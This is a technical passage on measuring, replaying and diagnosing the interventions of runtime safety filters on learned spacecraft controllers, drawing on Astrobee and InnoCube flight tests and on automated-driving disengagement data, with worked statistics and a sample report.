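### Hardware benches and tests in orbit

Hardware tests on the ground are closer to operation than simulation alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) ran learned controllers on representative flight hardware while a processor simulated the satellite's motion in real time. Tammam used a model satellite on an air bearing, with a robot arm to reproduce its changes in position. One learned controller and a conventional one had achieved similar accuracy in simulation, but on the bench the learned controller remained stable while the conventional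 one could not stabilise the satellite. Two policies with equal intervention rates in simulation could also differ greatly on hardware.

A few learned controllers have also flown in orbit, including the pointing controller of Hobbs and colleagues and an attitude controller on the small satellite InnoCube. *LeLaR* (2025) reports that the InnoCube controller, trained entirely in simulation, performed robustly in repeated pointing manoeuvres. The paper compares the results in orbit with simulations and with the satellite's standard controller under the same mission conditions. Intervention rates need the same kind of comparison between simulation and orbit.

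The clearest published case of an automatic override comes from inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a learned policy controlled Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that moves with fans. The policy flew the robot for about seven minutes on 27 May 2025 and attempted eight manoeuvres, including an undocking, two rotations and two dockings.

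During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software switched from the policy to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though ground control had lost the signal.

This switch resembles a simplex filter, but it compared the robot's position with its intended position instead of predicting whether the next command would leave a safe set. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause of the override, but they suspect a problem with the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the override may be weak evidence about the quality of the policy.

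The Astrobee team had tested the policy extensively before the flight. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, as small as those in the docking study. The team varied the robot's mass in training because they did not know whether it would carry a payload. In simulation, the policy stopped within 0.1 m and 20 degrees of the target in about 92 per cent of cases.

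The 8 per cent failure rate in simulation is not directly comparable with the one override in eight manoeuvres in orbit (12.5 per cent). The simulated cases were movements to random positions, not dockings, and a failure to reach the goal is not the same event as an override. The flight sample is also so small that, if the manoeuvres were independent trials, the true override rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 53 per cent. A policy with an 8 per cent failure rate would fail at least once in eight attempts about half the time, so the flight neither supports nor contradicts the simulated figure.

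The simulations predicted one fault. In NASA's simulator, the policy let the robot drift sideways and turn away from its intended attitude more than the standard controller did. In ground tests, with the robot floating on air above a granite table, the policy showed the same tendencies but stayed within the robot's limits for success. This is evidence that a fault can carry over from simulation to hardware, but it doesn't show how often a filter would intervene.

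No published orbital test seems to report both the intervention rate measured in orbit and the simulated rate for the same policy and filter. Until one does, engineers have to treat the simulated rate as a forecast.

### Disengagement reports from automated driving

Automated driving has a much larger record of people and software taking over from a controller in operation. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, companies testing automated cars on public roads in California had to report their *disengagements* each year, meaning the times the automated mode switched off because of a fault or the test driver took control for safety. Readers often divided disengagements by miles driven to rank companies.

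The ranking is unreliable because a company's takeover rate depends on where it drives, just as a spacecraft's rate can depend on its starting states. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles on motorways and one per 50 miles in cities. A company that drives 90% of its miles on motorways and 10% in cities would report 2.9 takeovers per 1,000 miles. Another company with the same car that drives 10% of its miles on motorways and 90% in cities would report 18.1, about six times as many.

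Test drivers also differ in how early they take over. A cautious driver acts as a filter with a wider buffer than a relaxed driver's, but nobody has recorded the settings of either. If a company tells its drivers to wait longer, its takeover rate can fall even though the car is no better and the tests are more dangerous. A company can also lower its rate by avoiding difficult roads, where it would learn the most. Spacecraft engineers, by contrast, can record the exact settings of a software filter and use the same ones in simulation and in flight.

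### Testing a prediction with a few flights

An engineer can test whether a simulation predicts the intervention rate in flight by writing down a prediction before the first flight. The filter and the tolerance for counting a correction have to be the same in simulation and in flight. The engineer also has to state in advance which flights will count. Otherwise, anyone could too easily dismiss a flight that contradicts the prediction as unusual.

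The prediction should be a range, because both chance and errors in the simulator affect the result. Suppose the filter intervened in 20 of 1,000 simulated approaches, or 2 per cent. The engineer then repeats the simulation with the largest plausible sensor errors, delays and thruster errors, and the share rises to 10 per cent. The mission will make ten approaches. If $p$ is the share of approaches with an intervention, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ of them in ten is

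$$
P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{10-k}.
$$

If $p = 0.02$, there is a 98 per cent chance that at most one approach will have an intervention. If $p = 0.10$, there is a 99 per cent chance that at most three will. The engineer therefore predicts interventions on between zero and three approaches.

Engineers can log the filter's corrections in monitor-only mode only where a violation would do no harm. For example, the deputy can approach an empty point in space, far from any other craft, while the filter computes its corrections as if a chief were there. Close to a real chief, the filter has to stay on, but the share of approaches with any intervention can still be compared with the simulated share.

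Some missions may instead fly a proven controller and run the policy and filter in the background. This is even safer, but the policy then issues commands in states that the proven controller has produced. The simulation has to use the same arrangement, or the simulated and operational intervention rates won't be comparable.

If the filter intervenes in four of the ten approaches, the simulator is probably missing something important, because a result that high had only about a 1 per cent chance even under the pessimistic assumptions. The engineer should stop relying on the simulated rate until the cause is clear.

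A result inside the range is much weaker evidence. If the true share of approaches with an intervention were 30 per cent, fifteen times the original estimate, three or fewer of ten approaches would still have one about 65 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that two of the ten approaches have an intervention. The result is within the predicted range, but it is higher than the 2 per cent from the original simulation would suggest. The engineer can update the estimate with

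$$
p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{sim}} + k}{w + n},
$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated share, $k$ is the number of flights with an intervention, $n$ is the number of flights, and $w$ is the number of real flights that the simulation is worth as evidence.

| Weight given to the simulation, *w* | New estimate after two interventions in ten flights |
|---|---|
| 1,000 flights | 2.2% |
| 50 flights | 5% |
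| 10 flights | 11% |

Setting $w$ to 1,000 counts a simulated approach as equal to a real one, so ten flights can hardly change the estimate. A smaller weight makes more sense for a new spacecraft whose simulator has never been checked against real flights. The engineer should choose the weight before the flights, preferably from how well earlier simulations predicted the behaviour of similar craft.

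Margins can make a small number of flights far more informative. Suppose the engineer simulates each of the ten approaches many times from its actual starting state, records the lowest margin in each run, and takes the median for each approach. If the simulator is accurate, each real approach has an even chance of having a lowest margin below its median. The chance that all ten do is one in 1,024. Ten such flights would be strong evidence that the real craft flies closer to its limits than the simulated one, even if the filter never intervened.

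This comparison works only if the margins are correct. If they come from the same navigation estimate that the policy and filter used, a constant error in that estimate can hide the difference. The engineer should therefore calculate them from the path reconstructed after the flight.

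## Tracing interventions to their causes and choosing a response

When an intervention rate is higher than predicted, the engineer has to find out why before changing anything. Retraining the policy will not help if the filter is too conservative, and loosening the filter would be dangerous if the policy commands unsafe actions. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs a detailed log and simulations restarted from moments in the log.

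### What to log

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| State estimate, its uncertainty and the raw measurements | Restarting the flight in simulation and spotting sudden jumps in the estimate |
| All other policy inputs, such as the Sun's direction | Reproducing the policy's command |
| The policy's command and the command sent | Calculating the size and direction of the correction |
| Active constraint, safety margin and any slack | Identifying the rule involved and whether the filter relaxed it |
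| The filter's computing time and solver status | Finding timeouts and steps without a safe command |
| Versions and settings of the policy and filter | Replaying the event with the same software |

The record should start some seconds before the intervention and continue after it. At one step per second, recording 100 four-byte numbers per step takes up about 24 kB a minute.

Engineers sometimes leave the uncertainty of the state estimate out of the record of an intervention, although the navigation software usually computes it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers safety filters on unmanned aircraft, requires the component that supplies the filter's data to output the update rate, accuracy, precision and latency of those data. A spacecraft could store the same four values with each intervention.

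### Replaying an intervention

A replay estimates what would have happened if the filter had not intervened:

1. Load the logged version of the policy and set the simulator to the logged state.
2. Carry out the blocked command, then let the policy fly without the filter for a fixed time.
3. Record any violation, when it happens and the lowest margin.
4. Mark the intervention as *needed* if a violation follows, or if the craft ends up in a state from which the backup controller could no longer keep it safe. Otherwise, mark it as *needless*.

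The automated-driving company Waymo has used such replays on a large scale. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a test driver on board. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened in the seconds after each disengagement if the driver had not taken over. They used the software version the car was running at the time, because later versions had already been improved using lessons from the same events.

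More than 99.9 per cent of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. That count covers every disengagement, and only a tiny fraction involved safety, so it does not show that the drivers were overcautious. The remaining replays produced 29 simulated contacts, while the whole data set contains 18 real ones. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because they had to model how other road users would have reacted. Docking replays avoid this problem because a passive chief does not react, unless several controlled craft fly together.

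After a real flight, an engineer cannot check a replay against what would have happened without the filter. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes the same problem in real driving, where each episode has only one outcome, and uses a simulator that can run the same world twice. An engineer can test a replay procedure the same way, by simulating a flight with the filter on, replaying each intervention from the estimated state, and comparing the result with an unfiltered run from the true state.

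The replay should start at the intervention. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns failed drives with a modified planner, starting only shortly before the failure because an earlier start could change the whole trajectory. If a spacecraft replay started a minute early, the simulated craft might never reach the state in which the policy gave the blocked command.

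#### Choosing the time horizon

A replay that is too short, like an implicit filter with too short a horizon, can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. The final-state check in step 4 catches such cases.

If the replay is too long, the policy may make an unrelated mistake minutes later, and the engineer would wrongly mark a harmless command as dangerous. The engineer can try several replay lengths and choose one beyond which the number of needed interventions hardly changes. Each constraint may need its own replay length, since a speed violation can appear within seconds while a battery or temperature violation may take many minutes.

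The time from the intervention to the simulated violation also shows how early the filter acted. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) measured this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the filter took over after an average of 127.4 steps. Without the filter, the violation came after an average of 130.2 steps, about 9 ms later.

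#### Errors in the replay

The logged state is an estimate, so the engineer should replay each intervention from many states drawn from the estimate's uncertainty. With 100 replays, a reasonable rule is to call the intervention needed if at least 95 end in a violation, needless if at most five do, and undecided otherwise. These replays do not account for a constant navigation error that the stated uncertainty leaves out. If a reconstructed flight path is available, the replay should start from that instead.

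Replaying parts of the flight without interventions tests the simulator itself, because the simulated path should match the recorded one. The microgrid researchers made a similar comparison between their simple model and a high-fidelity simulator. With a single solar generator connected to the main grid, the two voltages differed by at most 0.08 per cent over 100 runs. The filter had taken over when the voltage was 0.46 per cent below the limit, so a 0.08 per cent error would probably not have changed the result. However, the comparison used the backup controller, and the models might differ more under a reckless one.

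Classifying interventions only as needed or needless hides near misses. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated drives as crash, near-crash, high-risk or risk scenarios by how little time was left before a collision. Spacecraft interventions can be graded similarly by the lowest margin in each replay.

### Sorting interventions by cause

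| Cause | Signs in the log | Usual replay result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy error | Accurate estimate, familiar state, similar bad commands in similar states | Violation in nearly every replay |
| Conservative filter | Small correction while the craft is well inside the limit | No violation |
| Bad state estimate | Measurement gap, sudden jump or large uncertainty just before the intervention | Depends on the starting state drawn |
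| Unfamiliar state | Policy inputs outside the range covered in training, often with erratic commands | Often a violation, without recovery |
| Conflicting constraints | Several active constraints, with non-zero slack or no solution | Violation of at least one constraint |

The engineer should check the state estimate first, because an error there makes the other evidence unreliable. The engineer can then use slack to find conflicts between constraints, and compare states with the training data to find unfamiliar ones. For the remaining interventions, the replay helps to show whether the policy erred or the filter was being cautious.

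A state can be unfamiliar to a learned controller without looking unusual to an engineer. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a policy that learned to steer a car around one corner but leaves the lane at a slightly different one. A safety controller can keep the car in its lane, but repeated switching between the two controllers may make it weave. The log would then contain many interventions with the same cause.

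Constraints can conflict even when each is reasonable on its own. In their 2023 simulations of several inspecting craft, Dunlap and colleagues found that decentralised filters sometimes failed to keep the craft safe, but found no such failures with a centralised filter. If no safe command exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements where possible. The designers should decide before the flight which constraint may be relaxed.

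#### Forty interventions

Suppose that in 500 simulated approaches of 600 one-second steps each, the filter intervenes 40 times, never on consecutive steps. The engineer replays each intervention 100 times with a 60-second horizon and then sorts them by cause. These invented results show how the two classifications combine:

| Cause | Needed | Needless | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy error | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
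| Conservative filter | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Bad state estimate | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar state | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting constraints | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 8 | 40 |

Between 18 and 26 of the interventions were needed, depending on how the undecided ones are classified. Ordinary policy errors caused only 12. If all 12 occurred when the deputy braked late between 20 and 30 m from the chief, they probably come from a single fault that retraining could fix. A policy with only 25 interventions in the same test would be worse if policy errors made 22 of them necessary.

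### Choosing a response

Individual causes are easier to interpret alongside the results of the whole test. In the next table, "high" and "low" rates are relative to those of reference controllers flown behind the same filter.

| Intervention rate | Corrections | Task success, filter on | Filter-off result | Likely diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | High | Safe and successful | Competent policy | Accept |
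| Low | Small | Low | Safe but unsuccessful | Policy avoids the task or cannot finish it | Retrain for the task |
| Low | Any | High | Many violations | Policy depends on the filter, or the filter's limit is too loose | Check the limit, then retrain |
| High | Small | High | Safe and successful | Conservative filter | Retune the filter, or accept |
| High | Large | High | Many violations | Filter masks policy faults | Retrain |
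| High | Large | Low | Safe and successful | Faulty filter or conflicting constraints | Repair or retune the filter |
| High in some conditions | Large | Low in those conditions | Violations in those conditions | Unfamiliar states | Narrow the operating conditions, then retrain |
| High after measurement gaps | Varied | High | Safe when the state is accurate | Bad state estimate | Narrow the operating conditions until navigation improves |
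| Low | Small | High | Obeys every rule but does something harmful | Missing constraint | Add a constraint |

Real results may fit two rows at once, so the table is a starting point for replays and further tests.

Retuning the filter lowers the intervention rate without any training. ASTM recommends choosing a trigger threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate and stating that rate in the specification. The 14 needless interventions give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate. But a looser filter also intervenes later when it is needed, so the engineer should rerun the 18 needed cases with the new setting and repeat the proof of safety.

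Narrowing the operating conditions suits faults that occur only in certain places or at certain times. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the draft ASTM standard, describes how to find gaps in a filter's coverage. At every operating point, the system needs a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can keep the craft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid operation there. If the five interventions in unfamiliar states all began with a sideways speed that training never included, the mission could exclude such starts until retraining covers them.

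Adding a constraint usually raises the intervention rate, because the filter now blocks commands that it used to pass. The policy has not become worse, so the engineer should start a new count.

Accepting a high intervention rate is harder to justify when the policy is faulty. ASTM advises designers not to use a filter as a substitute for designing the controller well. Some researchers are less strict and see no fault in a policy that depends on a permanently active filter.

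### Retraining from interventions

Interventions reveal states in which the policy needs more practice. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early method of using interventions to retrain the policy during operation. When the policy issues a command that the backup controller might not recover from, the backup takes over. The policy continues in *shadow mode*, still producing commands that the craft does not carry out.

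At each step, a simulator computes where the policy's command would have led. The training algorithm stores the result with its normal reward, or with a large penalty if the filter would have blocked the command, and then updates the network. The policy regains control when the craft is far enough from the switching boundary or a simulation predicts that it will not soon trigger the filter again. Hamilton and colleagues later described a similar use of simulated consequences but did not test it.

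Phan and colleagues tried their method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. They then tested four versions of the policy from the same 1,000 starts without the backup:

| Updates | Runs with a command the filter would block | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | −9,137 |
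| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | −684 |

The average return fell at first, so an early check could have led an engineer to abandon retraining that later worked well. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the figures apply only to that layout.

The backup took over in 4.6 per cent of the 10,000 runs. The policy changed during those runs, and the intervention rate fell from 10 per cent for the original version to 0.8 per cent for the final one. The overall rate describes neither version, because an intervention rate is meaningful only for a single version of the policy.

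#### Copying the backup or penalising the policy

Phan and colleagues did not train their policy to copy the backup's commands, because it might then perform as poorly as the backup. Zhou and colleagues measured this loss of performance in a simulation of an underpowered car climbing a hill with a speed limit at the top. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit, while a policy trained on the safety controller's corrections took 89.3.

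Their alternative computes new trajectories that obey the limit while staying as close as possible to what the original policy would have done. A policy trained on these trajectories needed only 84.9 steps and triggered no interventions. Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the performance lost through a filter's corrections. The bound includes the probability of three or more interventions in an episode, multiplied by roughly half the square of the episode's length, so repeated corrections can reduce performance much more than isolated ones.

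The microgrid study compared shadow-mode retraining with training on the backup's commands and found similar benefits. One likely reason copying did no harm is that the researchers also stored the policy's blocked command with a large penalty, so the policy still learned what to avoid. To trigger the filter, they searched 100,000 starting states for ones where small input changes would mislead the policy, and found five to eight in each configuration. The retrained policies still failed from some of these states when the backup returned control soonest, but succeeded from all of them when it kept control longer and so produced more training data. The researchers retrained and tested on the same states, however, so the result does not show that the policies would handle new ones.

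*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao et al., 2024) extended the approach to learning on a physical four-legged robot. A verified "teacher" controller takes over near the safety boundary, and its commands replace the policy's in the training data. The teacher keeps control for a set time, which brings the robot well inside the safe region and provides several corrected examples.

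For a spacecraft, retraining on the ground is easier to check. The engineer can train on the needed interventions and leave out the needless ones, which would teach the policy the filter's excess caution. It also makes sense to hold some interventions back from training, for example four of the 12 policy errors, and test the new policy on them. The new policy then needs a full test with the filter off, from new starting states, before it flies.

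### Setting an alarm for a rising rate

During operation, an alarm can warn the team that the craft, its sensors or its surroundings have changed. The simplest version counts recent approaches with an intervention. Suppose 2 per cent of approaches normally have one, and the alarm sounds when at least three of the last 20 do. Any given set of 20 approaches has a 0.7 per cent chance of triggering it at the normal rate, and a 32 per cent chance if the rate rises to 10 per cent. The alarm may therefore take a long time to detect even a fivefold increase.

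A running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum, makes better use of the order of events. With $p_0$ for the normal rate and $p_1$ for the rate that the team wants to detect, the score after approach $n$ is

$$
S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + w_n), \qquad
w_n = \begin{cases}
\ln (p_1/p_0) & \text{after an intervention}\\
\ln \frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

For rates of 2 and 10 per cent, each approach with an intervention adds 1.61 to the score and each clean one subtracts 0.085. If the alarm sounds at a score of 4, two interventions cannot trigger it from zero, but three will if at most nine clean approaches come between the first and the last. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The team can choose the threshold by simulating long series of approaches at both rates.

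One full reversal of thrust close to the chief may justify stopping the approach at once, whatever the recent intervention rate. The team should also investigate an unusually low rate, since the filter may have stopped working or a navigation error may be hiding violations. ASTM requires designers to ensure that failures of the filter's components are detected and handled. The team can check for such failures by occasionally giving a copy of the filter an unsafe command, without sending the result to the thrusters, and confirming that it responds.

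Before the flight, the team should decide how to respond to each alarm. For a docking mission, the response might be to retreat to a safe distance, replay the recent interventions and resume only after finding the cause.

### Standards and reporting

The ASTM standard, whose 2021 edition ASTM still lists as active, has no requirement for recording interventions. Its numbered requirements cover the filter's design, including its coverage, timing, thresholds and data quality. Flight recording has a separate standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Flight Data and Voice Recording in Small Aircraft* (2021). Both standards are for aircraft, so a spacecraft team should write its own logging requirements into the mission specification.

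An honest report of an intervention rate should contain:

- the versions and settings of the policy and filter, and whether the policy trained with a filter or a penalty;
- the tolerance for counting a correction, and the denominator;
- the number of episodes and their starting conditions, and whether they were simulated or real;
- the rate with its margin of error, and the typical and largest corrections;
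- task success and violations with the filter on and off;
- the numbers of needed, needless and undecided interventions, with the replay horizon;
- any excluded runs, timeouts or gaps in the log.

For the invented test above, with a few more invented details, the report could be as short as this:

> Policy version 12, trained without a filter, flew 500 new simulated approaches with version 3 of an explicit ASIF filtering its commands. The filter changed 40 of 300,000 commands by more than 1 per cent of the thrust limit, in 31 approaches (6.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.4 to 8.7 per cent). The median correction was 0.08 N and the largest was 1.2 N. With the filter on, the policy docked in 462 approaches and broke a constraint in 3. With it off, the policy docked in 458 and broke a constraint in 17. In 60-second replays of the 40 interventions, 18 were needed, 14 were unnecessary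 and 8 were undecided. We excluded no runs, and the filter never timed out.
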